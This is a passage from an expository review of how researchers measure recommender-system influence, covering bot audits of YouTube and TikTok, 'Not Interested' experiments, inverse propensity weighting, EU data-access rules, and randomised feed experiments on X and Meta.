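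The study is stronger evidence against the simpler claim that YouTube leads anyone who keeps clicking its suggestions to ever more extreme videos. For these histories, the videos the bots watched did not become more partisan over time.

People don't browse by fixed rules, though, and the choice of rule can greatly affect the results. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* found in a simulation that blind clicking led users towards extreme content, while choosing by preference did not. Because the researchers set each simulated user's preferences, they could also compute what that user would have picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender. The YouTube study has no equivalent figure.

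Averages can also hide rare cases. The team copied many far-right histories, so people who already watched such content were well represented. But someone whom recommendations might radicalise would probably start with a centrist history, and the study copied only 32 of those. If one centrist in a hundred were susceptible, there would be a 72% chance that the study included no susceptible centrists.

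### How long YouTube "remembers"

A second experiment tested how recommendations respond when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from one of 44 far-right viewing histories, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. The researchers measured the "forgetting time", the number of videos a bot watched after the switch before its recommendations looked like those of a centrist with no far-right past.

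The sidebar's recommendations became moderate after roughly 30 videos, whether the bot had already watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The homepage changed more slowly. Its average score also became moderate after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the change.

The sidebar may have reflected little of the viewer's history to begin with, because it appears next to a video that is already playing and can depend more on that video than on what the viewer watched before. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) found support for this in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, using bots that watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic. The topic became clearly more common on the homepage, but the recommendations beside videos barely changed.

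Thirty videos is also hard to convert into days, because the bots went through several months of viewing in two or three days. If YouTube gives less weight to older viewing, a real person who watches a few videos a week might see a different pattern.

The moderating effect may not hold on other platforms. Pecher and colleagues ran 68 accounts on TikTok in September 2025 and January 2026, using a language model to decide which videos matched each account's interests. The results varied too much by topic for a single average to describe them well. TikTok personalised much more strongly for cooking than for vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth conspiracy theory, and it steered accounts interested in vaccines or climate change towards neutral videos. US politics was an exception, as TikTok kept recommending it and drifted towards left-leaning videos.

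### Cloning a TikTok account

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used several accounts with identical histories to test a complaint many TikTok users make, that pressing "Not Interested" on a video doesn't stop similar ones. Because the accounts had the same past, any later difference would come from the button.

The researchers made the accounts by cloning. While an account watches videos, the app sends messages to TikTok about what it watched and for how long. The researchers recorded those messages, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them again. This gave the new account the same history without playing any videos. To check the method, they requested the next 200 videos for an original account, four clones and three blank accounts, using a request that doesn't report to TikTok whether anyone watched. The clones got far more cooking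 videos than the blank accounts, and the number they got was statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

Unlike Hosseinmardi's bots, these accounts do not copy real people. The original is a bot with one interest, either cooking, fitness or sports betting. The experiment had three phases, each 200 videos long:

1. The original account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the rest.
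2. Four clones of that account signalled that they had lost interest. Two skipped everything. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".
3. One account from each pair carried on as before. The other went back to watching videos on the topic.

The team ran this procedure five times for each topic, 15 runs in total. In the table, "returned" means the account that went back to watching got significantly more of the topic than its twin that kept objecting.

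| | Topic's share of feed in phase 1 (blank account) | "Not Interested" beat skipping | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% (8.5%) | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% (1.5%) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% (1.5%) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All | | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Both signals reduced the topic, and "Not Interested" usually reduced it more. In the other five runs, the researchers found no clear difference between the two.

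The last two columns don't show whether the effect of the "Not Interested" button wears off by itself. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reports that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes once users stop pressing the button, but the accounts in phase 3 also started watching the topic to the end again. A feed that responds to that is arguably working as it should. To test whether the effect fades without renewed watching, researchers could leave a clone alone for a few weeks and then use the silent request to look at its next 200 videos.

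The lower rate of return after "Not Interested" also has two possible explanations. TikTok may give the button a lasting effect on recommendations, or accounts that had pressed it may have received so few videos on the topic that they had little chance to start watching them again.

### Does the button work for people?

Bots use feedback buttons more persistently than people do. On YouTube, Liu, Wu and Resnick's bots pressed "Not interested" whenever a video from an unwanted topic appeared on the homepage. This removed 88% of such recommendations on average, more than any other method the researchers tried. *Does This Button Work?*, a study of 22,722 volunteers by Firefox maker Mozilla, found that the same button prevented only 11% of bad recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

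The two figures measure different things. The bots' figure is the fall in one topic's share of the homepage after repeated presses, with no other viewing to affect the recommendations. Mozilla's volunteers objected to many kinds of videos, then went on using YouTube as usual, and some probably watched videos similar to the ones they had rejected. YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", as 9to5Google reported, because doing so could create echo chambers. Someone who presses the button to get rid of a topic may therefore be using it for something it wasn't designed to do.

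Many people never press the button. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users that accompanied the bot study, 44% did not know it existed. On TikTok, users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu to find it. A record with no complaints is therefore poor evidence that the user was content.

### Watching to the end is not consent

In a preliminary test directly relevant to interpreting behavioural traces, Kaplan and colleagues made six clones of an account interested in cooking. Two kept watching cooking videos to the end, two skipped them, and two watched them to the end and then pressed "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the next videos for the first pair, 16% for the second and 4.75% for the third.

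The accounts in the first and third pairs treated each cooking video identically until the last moment. An analyst with only watch times would conclude that all four accounts liked cooking, although two of them had objected to every cooking video they saw. Tech Policy Press lists this confusion of behaviour with preference among the common criticisms of research on recommenders. TikTok evidently uses the button press when it gets one, but for everyone who hasn't pressed the button, it has to infer preferences from what they watch and skip.

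Real viewing histories suggest that this guess serves people worse on some topics than on others. The Washington Post collected the TikTok histories of nearly 900 Americans, covering 14.8 million videos. The Post compared how often a topic appeared in the 50 videos before and after someone watched or skipped a video about it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025). Undoing the effect of one fully watched video took 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health. One woman learned from mental health videos that she might have ADHD, which led to a diagnosis and helpful treatment, but afterwards she could not get the videos off her feed.

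TikTok objected that the method does not reflect how its system works. The comparison also attributes the whole increase to the first video, even though later viewing contributes to it. Someone who watches a video about anxiety to the end may be having a bad evening and watch the next three as well, and those three also affect what follows. Cloning an account could fix this, since one copy could watch the video while another skipped it, with both behaving identically from then on. Even so, the histories can show changes in a person's interests that bots with one fixed interest cannot. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on a parallel project, suggested that mental health may be a topic people want only sometimes. If someone finishes a video because they want the topic that evening, the software may keep recommending the topic after they stop wanting it.

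The accounts that went back to watching are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who marks betting videos "Not Interested" for a month and then watches one to the end may have changed their mind, or may be trying to quit gambling and have slipped. As with Nadia, past behaviour and what someone would endorse on reflection are different baselines, and here they conflict.

### Measuring stereotypes with copied accounts

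No one has yet used either design to test for gender or racial stereotypes. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* gave each account a typically male or typically female set of interests. Copying real users' histories would avoid that weakness, because real people mix interests such as football and make-up. But replacing the partisan score with a "femininity" score and repeating the subtraction would not be enough.

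The reason is that a pull towards the middle means something different for gender. In the YouTube study, the middle was the political centre, so a pull towards it looked reassuring. For a woman, there are two middles, the average for all users and the average for women, and only a pull towards the second would be gender stereotyping. Suppose make-up is 45% of what everyone on a site watches and 70% of what women watch. Three women's histories are copied, and bots follow the recommendations from there:

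| Make-up in her own record | If the site pulls her towards everyone's average | If it pulls her towards women's average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Rises | Rises |
| 60% | Falls | Rises |
| 90% | Falls | Falls |

Only the woman in the middle row, whose record lies between the two averages, can reveal which average is influencing the recommendations. Researchers would need many people like her. The extreme viewers whom Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately oversampled would be the least useful. Averaging over all women could also hide stereotyping, as in the earlier example of two book readers.

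As with the gendered test accounts, a pull towards women's average could come from viewing habits alone. Cloning could isolate the effect of stated gender, because researchers register a cloned account before giving it a history. Where a platform asks for gender, they could register several clones as women and several as men, then give them all the same viewing history. If feeds differed more between the two groups than within each group, stated gender would be the cause. Researchers could also use the clones to test whether "Not Interested" removes make-up videos as quickly for accounts registered as women as for those registered as men.

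Race is harder to test because accounts usually have no race field to change. Researchers could copy the histories of people who have told them their race, then compare people of different races with similar viewing. *Interactive Counterfactual Exploration of Algorithmic Harms in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a tool that makes a similar comparison for gender. When a user asks "what if I were a man?", the tool finds real men with the most similar tastes and shows what they were recommended. These matches are only as good as the recorded tastes, and two people who match on film genres may differ in many other ways that affect their recommendations. Searches might contain clues to race, such as dialect, but Kaplan's method can copy only the videos an account watched in its feed.

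Both designs would also need a better measure of content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video on a channel the same score, and Kaplan and colleagues used a language model to identify fitness videos from their descriptions and hashtags. But a fitness channel can post a sensible exercise routine one day and a lecture on what men find attractive the next. To count stereotyped messages, coders would have to watch the videos. They should measure the share of make-up videos in a feed separately, because a make-up tutorial may contain no message about how women ought to be.

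## Natural experiments and corrections applied to existing logs

Logs of real behaviour, unlike bots' records, reflect both people's own choices and the platform's influence on them. To separate the two without running an experiment, researchers look for events that changed what people saw for reasons unrelated to their tastes, or adjust the logs for how often the platform showed each item.

### A sudden rush to one product

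Someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon may click on a hat recommended beside them. Simply counting clicks would attribute this one to the recommender, but people who need gloves often need a hat too, and this shopper might have searched for one anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) call a recommendation click a convenience click if the shopper would have found the product anyway, and they tried to estimate how many of Amazon's recommendation clicks were of this kind.

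The researchers had nine months of browsing records, ending in May 2014, from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. Amazon's web addresses included a code for how the visitor had reached each page, so the researchers could separate clicks on "Customers who bought this also bought" from direct visits through search or browsing. They then looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed steady.

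In this invented case, a television presenter praises the gloves:

| | Ordinary day | Day of the rush |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the gloves page | 100 | 1,100 |
| Clicks from there to the hat | 12 | 42 |
| Direct visits to the hat | 50 | 50 |

The 1,000 extra visits brought 30 extra clicks on the hat. Dividing one change by the other gives the rate at which the recommendation causes clicks:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\Delta\,\text{clicks}}{\Delta\,\text{visits}} = \frac{42-12}{1100-100} = 3\%$$

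At that rate, the 100 visits on an ordinary day produce at most 3 clicks that would not have happened otherwise. The remaining clicks, at least 9 of the usual 12 (75%), are convenience clicks.

The rush is an instrumental variable, so it must affect clicks on the hat only by bringing people to the gloves page. When the writer George Saunders promoted one book on television, viewers may have become curious about all his books, so using that jump in traffic could give a misleading estimate. Steady direct visits to the recommended product are evidence that interest in it did not rise. Perfectly steady visits were too rare to be useful, so Sharma and colleagues let them vary over a week by up to 30% of the size of the jump. That left 4,314 jumps, each to at least five times the product's usual daily traffic.

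For these products, the causal rate was about 3%, and at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. Recommendations of all kinds accounted for about 30% of visits to product pages. If they caused about a quarter of those visits, as with these products, they caused roughly 8% of all product-page visits. That is in line with a randomised trial on a Latin American shopping site, in which recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%.

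The "at least" is justified only if people in the rush respond to recommendations as much as regular visitors do. If they came only to look at the gloves and ignored everything else, 3% is too low for regular visitors and 75% is too high. Sharma and colleagues found that rushes brought in more people than usual with a strong interest in the product's category, which is somewhat reassuring. The method can also err in the other direction. A newcomer who wants a hat may click the link instead of searching, so direct visits stay flat although demand has risen, and the method counts the click as caused by the recommendation even though the newcomer would otherwise have searched for the hat.

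The products were more popular than average, ebooks were over-represented, and each product page showed every visitor the same recommendations. The 75% figure therefore doesn't apply to today's video feeds. Amazon shoppers usually have something in mind and can search for it, whereas TikTok viewers often don't know the next video exists, so the share of viewing that would have happened anyway could be much smaller on a feed. The method would also be hard to repeat there, because it uses direct visits to estimate demand and most short videos probably get few. The study did not measure stereotypes or whether anyone's tastes changed.

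### Random variation inside Netflix

The recommender itself also creates unplanned comparisons. Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn how people respond. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* treats this variation as a natural experiment among viewers with the same recorded characteristics, and uses it to fit a model of viewing by about two million Americans over 35 days in 2025.

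The study compares users who are recommended a title by Netflix with average users who are not. Suppose a recommendation doubles anyone's chance of watching a film, from 1% to 2% for an average user and from 8% to 16% for the users Netflix picks. The gap to explain is the difference between 16% and 1%, or 15 percentage points.

| Part of the gap | In the example | Netflix estimate |
|---|---|---|
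| Selection: the chosen users were likelier to watch anyway | 8 − 1 = 7 points (47%) | 51.3% |
| Exposure: what a recommendation does for an average user | 2 − 1 = 1 point (7%) | 6.8% |
| Targeting: the extra effect on the chosen users | 8 − 1 = 7 points (47%) | 41.9% |

Exposure and targeting both require a recommendation, so about half the gap is platform influence. This does not contradict the Amazon result, which is a share of clicks on recommendations rather than a share of a gap between two sets of users.

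The 41.9% figure is less reliable than it appears because the model assumes that a recommendation boosts a given title equally for every user. The larger effect on the chosen users therefore follows from the model's mathematical form and their stronger initial interest. The model does not account for some people trusting recommendations more than others. Its predictions of how viewers switch between titles matched a separate randomised experiment fairly well (a correlation of 0.86), but that experiment did not directly test the three-way split.

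The model also estimates that completely random recommendations would make someone 16% less likely to watch anything on a given day. Most viewing would therefore continue, though people might watch different things. The study does not report whether men's and women's viewing would become more alike.

### Dividing by the chance of being shown

With the right logs, a platform can correct its records without waiting for a rush. If the site had a one-in-five chance of showing an item, each click on that item stands for five. Survey researchers have long used this idea, called inverse propensity weighting, and Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted it to recommenders. To estimate how many items someone would click if the site showed everything, add up:

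$$\sum_{i\ \text{shown}} \frac{\text{click}_i}{p_i}$$

Here $\text{click}_i$ is 1 if the person clicked item $i$ and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is the chance that the site would show it. Suppose the site with the three worlds has 100 make-up videos (A) and 100 football videos (B).

| | Chance of being shown (A / B) | Clicks (A / B) | Weighted clicks (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 8 / 2 | 16 / 4 |
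| World 2 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 8 / 2 | 10 / 10 |
| World 3, today | 0.5 / 0.5 | 8 / 2 | 16 / 4 |

In World 2, 8 ÷ 0.8 and 2 ÷ 0.2 both equal 10, so the weighting recovers the equal interest that the raw clicks don't show.

Dividing clicks by the number of items shown would have given the same answer here. Weighting is more accurate when the site favours some items within a type. Suppose it has an 80% chance of showing each of its 20 most promising football videos and a 5% chance of showing each of the other 80. On average, women see 16 videos from the first group and click 12% of them, and see 4 from the second and click 2%. That makes 1.92 + 0.08 = 2 clicks on 20 videos, an apparent click rate of 10%. The weighted total is 1.92 ÷ 0.8 + 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = 4, so women would click only 4% of the football videos if they saw all 100. If the site doesn't favour some make-up videos over others in this way,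 women do prefer make-up in this version of World 2, even though the unweighted click rates are equal.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on a complete table of film ratings. They revealed about 5% of the entries, with high ratings more likely to be revealed. For one deliberately bad set of predictions, the true average error was 2.58 stars. The unweighted estimate from the revealed ratings was 1.17 stars, and the weighted estimate was 2.58. The test favoured the method because the researchers themselves had set each rating's probability of being revealed.

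The method cannot help with items that the site never shows, because it would have to divide by zero. No reweighting of the four-video site's logs can show how Nadia would respond to the match highlights and the make-up tutorial together, since the site never offers that pair. Items with a very small chance of being shown also cause trouble. In the football example, a click on one of the 80 neglected videos counts as 20 clicks, so one accidental tap can outweigh everything else a woman did. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that such weights can dominate an estimate. Dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights usually makes the estimate more stable but introduces a small bias.

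Logs often omit each item's chance of being shown, so analysts estimate it, for example from the item's popularity. Suppose an analyst of World 2 wrongly assumes that every video had a 50% chance. The weighted clicks are then 16 and 4, and World 2 looks exactly like World 1. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), a survey of the field, calls checking such estimates an open problem. Researchers usually judge the estimates by whether recommendations improve, which is a weak test of their accuracy.

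Weighting also fails in World 3, even with correct probabilities, because it corrects for what the site shows today but not for the taste that last year's feed created.

A click on a displayed video also doesn't reveal whether the person would have found it without help. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) therefore weights the items that the system did not recommend as well. Suppose the site recommends each of 100 make-up videos with a chance of 0.8. Women watch 8 of the 80 recommended videos and find 1 of the other 20 through search. The estimated effect of recommending all 100 is:

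$$\frac{8}{0.8} - \frac{1}{0.2} = 10 - 5 = 5 \text{ videos}$$

Half of the viewing would have happened without recommendations. This calculation needs a log of everything people watched, however they found it.

### Taking the recommender's effect out of old data

Platforms could use the same correction to stop feedback loops when they retrain. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) weight each rating according to the chance that the previous version of the recommender would show that item to that user. The platform's software computes these chances, so nobody has to guess them. Dividing clicks by videos shown had much the same effect on the invented site with ten rounds of retraining.

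Many sites avoid recommending the same film twice, so a film's chance of being recommended drops to zero after the first time. Krauth and colleagues handle this by using the user's response from an earlier round, which assumes that the user would respond the same way now. If the feed has since changed the user's tastes, the earlier response is out of date.

In one simulation by Krauth and colleagues, the correction reduced the average squared prediction error from 2.00 to 1.82, a larger improvement than earlier methods achieved. The correction made users' recommendations less alike in one simulated environment and more alike in another. Training on randomly chosen items also made them more alike in the second environment, so feedback apparently did not cause the similarity there. Krauth and colleagues did not test the method on a live platform.

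Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, attempted something more ambitious. They tried to recover people's original ratings from a single table of later ones, with no exposure records or dates. They concede that this is impossible without strong assumptions. Theirs describe a recommender that repeatedly fills in ratings using similarities between items, and so strengthens the patterns that are already strongest. The method reverses this by shrinking strong patterns more than weak ones:

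$$\sigma_{\text{true}} = -\frac{1}{2\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{obs}}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of a pattern before and after the recommender's influence, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that influence. The team used $\alpha = 1$ on real data. At that value, the correction reduces an observed strength of 3 to 0.85 but barely changes an observed strength of 0.1.

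As expected, the method marked few ratings as affected on Jester, a joke-rating site that had no recommender (4% to 5%), and more on Netflix (27%) and three versions of MovieLens (28% to 38%). But it also marked 12% to 22% on sites that review food, wine and beer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that part of this comes from features that reviewers judge alike, such as a wine's age, so the method can count shared taste as a recommender's effect. This is a problem for studying stereotypes because the strongest pattern in the Netflix ratings appeared to be partly gendered. The method would shrink that pattern whether the recommender had created it or men and women had always liked different films.

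Newer work tries to reconstruct exposure without exposure logs. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) lets an item's chance of being shown change over time, as happens when a product is new or on promotion. For each click, the method generates examples of other items that the person probably saw and passed over, based partly on the assumption that sites tend to show similar items together. The method improved several existing recommenders, but better predictions do not prove that the reconstructed exposure was correct. If Nadia clicks a make-up tutorial, the method may count a second tutorial as shown beside it and ignored, when the site was actually showing her football.

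### Recording what people saw and what they chose

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by recording exposure directly. Robertson and colleagues did so for Google Search in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), an early version of a 2023 *Nature* article. In 2018 and again in 2020, American volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the search results they saw and the sites they visited. The study measured exposure to political news rather than stereotypes.

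Differences in the partisan news that Google showed people were small and inconsistent, and people's search terms and demographics explained at least part of these differences. Differences in the news people visited were clearer. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), strong Republicans' news visits were 0.10 further right than independents' in 2018 and 0.08 further right in 2020, after adjusting for other characteristics. Strong Democrats' visits were 0.10 further left than independents' in 2018 and 0.03 further left in 2020.

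This is good evidence that Google's results were not the main reason for the partisan gap in news reading. It does not show that the rest of the gap was free choice, because people also reach news through social media feeds, which have their own recommenders. Search also differs from a feed in that people type what they want, so their preferences affect the results before Google ranks anything.

For video feeds, the nearest equivalent is data donation, in which users download their own records and give them to researchers. The Danish study of young men and The Washington Post both used such records. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) argues that automated accounts lack the authenticity and variety of real ones. Its donors could edit their files before sending them, which protected their privacy, but some may have removed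 videos they found embarrassing.

A donated TikTok history lists when the person watched each video and for how long. Because the feed plays one video after another, a two-second entry usually means that TikTok showed the video and the user skipped it. The history therefore records roughly what the user was shown as well as what they chose to watch, although it may not separate feed videos from those the user searched for. It also omits the videos that TikTok considered but didn't show, and their chances of being shown, so it cannot support inverse propensity weighting.

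*SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, used TikTok histories donated by 100 people, with a median of 46,600 different videos each. Two-thirds of the donors were women. A researcher could use data like this to compare what TikTok showed women and men with similar earlier viewing, and how often each group skipped those videos. The study recruited donors through posters and social media announcements and paid them $15 each, so they would not represent TikTok users in general.

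In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) combined donated histories covering 2.65 million videos with a study of 68 people browsing their own feeds. They used a model that analyses pictures and sound because the same hashtag can label unrelated topics. For example, "#reddye" appeared on one video about hair and another about food colouring. People spent much of each day's viewing on a few topics, but those topics changed often. Recommendations became more individual over time and did not respond to what the user had just done. This fits the finding that TikTok's feed took dozens of videos to follow a bot's interests, and it means that comparing the feed just before and after a like could miss the like's effect. The same kind of model might help find stereotyped messages if human coders checked its results.

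### What data researchers can get

Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Amazon's shop. They do not cover Netflix, because it selects its own catalogue instead of hosting public uploads. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study a systemic risk in the EU, which can include discrimination. A national regulator decides on each application, and for the large video feeds this is usually Ireland's.

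| Method | Data it needs | Access in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rushes | Daily visits to each item, split into direct visits and recommendation clicks | By application, or from volunteers' browsers |
| Inverse propensity weighting | What each user saw and did, with the chance of each item being shown | By application, if the platform kept or can recompute the chances |
| Reweighted retraining | The same for every round of training | By application for the logs, but only the platform can deploy the result |
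| Recovering original ratings | One table of users' ratings | Public datasets, or by application |
| Exposure compared with choice | What each user saw, skipped and chose | From volunteers, or by application |

Under the rules, researchers may request users' exposure histories and the data behind personalised recommendations, among other data. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not hold the data, or if releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It could raise both objections to a request for the probability that each item was shown, which weighting requires, because it may discard these probabilities within seconds and they reveal how its ranking works.

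A separate part of Article 40 covers public data, such as posts and view counts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to such data. Public data would not be enough for most of these methods, because a view count does not record who saw a video or who skipped it. Volunteers can obtain their own histories under EU privacy law without a researcher having to apply, but neither law lets an outsider change what a platform recommends.

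## Randomised experiments with real users

Researchers have found other ways to change what people see. Some persuade a platform to cooperate, some build a site of their own, and others pay volunteers to change a setting or install a browser extension that rearranges the feed. If a lottery then decides who gets which recommendations, people's tastes cannot affect the assignment. The selection term that made the Lean In figures ambiguous is zero on average, and a plain comparison of the two groups estimates influence:

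$$E[Y \mid Z{=}1] - E[Y \mid Z{=}0] = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

Here $Z$ is 1 for people whom the lottery gives the new recommendations and 0 for everyone else, and $Y$ is the outcome. The result is an average, and it answers only the question that the lottery poses:

| What the lottery changes | What it could tell a site about people like Nadia |
|---|---|
| One item | Whether recommending a make-up tutorial makes them likelier to watch it |
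| A whole feed | What they would watch or believe with a different feed |
| The history the software learns from | What it would recommend today if it had shown them more football last month |

### A poster or a recommendation

A recommendation makes people aware of a film and also suggests that they will like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated the two effects in a six-month experiment with 1,006 users of MovieLens. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into threes with similar predictions. A lottery then put one film from each three into each of these groups:

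- Control films did not appear among the user's "top picks" or in the researchers' survey.
- Exposure-only films could appear in the survey, which showed a title and poster and asked how much the user expected to like the film, and how sure they were.
- Recommended films could appear in the survey and among the eight top picks on the home page.

MovieLens doesn't stream films, so the team had to infer viewing from ratings and users' own reports. The table covers the sets of three in which the site had shown or recommended a film.

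| Measure of viewing | Control films watched | Added by exposure | Added by recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new rating | 1.2% | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Evidence of recent viewing | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |

Exposure accounts for 46% of the total increase by the looser measure and 10% by the stricter one. The stricter measure is probably better, since the survey may have prompted people to rate films they had seen years earlier. The last column still doesn't isolate the effect of the message "you will like this", because a top pick could stay on the home page for several visits, and users also saw its predicted rating there and could click through to a trailer.

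Aridor and colleagues argue that recommendations work by changing what people believe about a film. Users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it, and about 3 percentage points less likely if they were very unsure of that rating than if they were certain. On average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on the rating users expected to give or on how unsure they were. For users who had been least sure, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the site's prediction and reduced uncertainty by about 2% of the scale.

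Changes that small would add only about 0.1 points to viewing, far less than the 1.8 points in the table. The comparison is biased against the theory, though, because the team could ask again only about films that people still hadn't watched, and someone whose mind a recommendation had changed would often have watched the film by then. Recommended films also drew many more visits to their details pages, while a poster in the survey drew none. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a later version of the study by Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, also concludes that information matters more than exposure.

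This experiment did not measure stereotypes, but its design could provide an estimate missing from the earlier calculations about men's and women's clicks. If a site randomly recommended some make-up and football videos to each person and withheld others, it could estimate separately for women and men the effect of a recommendation, which is $\tau$ in Yu and Elwert's formula.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

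In 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment that used this setting without X's help. The researchers recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

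About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished the study had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that turned the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and one that turned it off for people who had. The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points.

| Outcome | Turning it on (1,206 people) | Turning it off (3,759 people) |
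|---|---|---|
| Chooses policy priorities that Republicans favour | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every change in the middle column is statistically significant and none in the right-hand column is. That doesn't prove that the two switches differ, but the study's combined index of political opinions provides a better test. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off would have moved the index back by about 0.12 if it had reversed this effect, but the index moved 0.02 in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

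Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, which also changed their chronological feeds, because those feeds consist of posts from followed accounts. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Longtime users who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts as before.

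Some of these users' follows would not exist if the algorithm had not introduced the account, even though follows look like one of the clearest expressions of choice in a platform's records. Suppose Nadia follows ten accounts, two of them about make-up, and then follows five more make-up creators that an algorithm shows her. If all the accounts post equally often, make-up rises from 20% of her chronological feed to 47% (7 posts in 15). If make-up fills 50% of her algorithmic feed, the algorithm's estimated effect is 3 percentage points when that feed is compared with her current chronological feed, but 30 when it is compared with her original one.

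However, nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again, so the claim that its effects last relies on combining results from newcomers to the algorithm and longtime users. The newcomers, who had previously chosen the chronological feed, were slightly older and more often white and college-educated. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but people who change a default setting may also be more independent-minded, which is harder to adjust for.

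The experiment also randomised which feed people saw but not which accounts they followed, so it can't establish how much of the change in opinion came through the new accounts. A further experiment could turn the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off for another seven, and ask a random half of the participants at the switch to unfollow the accounts they had added while it was on.

### Why the Meta experiments found no change

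Until the X study, the best-known evidence on feeds and opinions came from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. One replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues recount that the political content changed substantially and people used the sites less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists related experiments that reduced reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political adverts, also without changing political attitudes.

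Participants in the feed-switching experiment on Meta's sites had already been using an algorithmic feed, so their situation resembles the right-hand column of the X table. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions in either experiment. Both results are therefore compatible with an algorithm that changes people's views early on, partly by affecting whom they follow, if those changes persist after it is turned off.

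The results are also compatible with Meta's algorithm never having had much effect. X is unusually political, it had a different owner with different aims, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts. Telling these explanations apart would take an experiment that turned Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it, and such people are hard to find.

Gauthier and colleagues also point to a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook altogether and became less polarised. This fits their account, since leaving the site removes the influence of both the algorithm and the accounts a person follows. But it also changes much else about a person's day.

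### Choosing freely from a slanted menu

Experiments that randomly assign people videos to watch remove the choice that matters on a real platform. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead let people choose what to watch and randomised the recommendations they chose from. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and based its recommendations on YouTube's own. The four studies included 8,883 people in the United States.

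In three of the studies, participants watched a starting video and then repeatedly picked the next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. The recommendations were either balanced, with two videos from each side of the debate, or slanted, with three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that did not.

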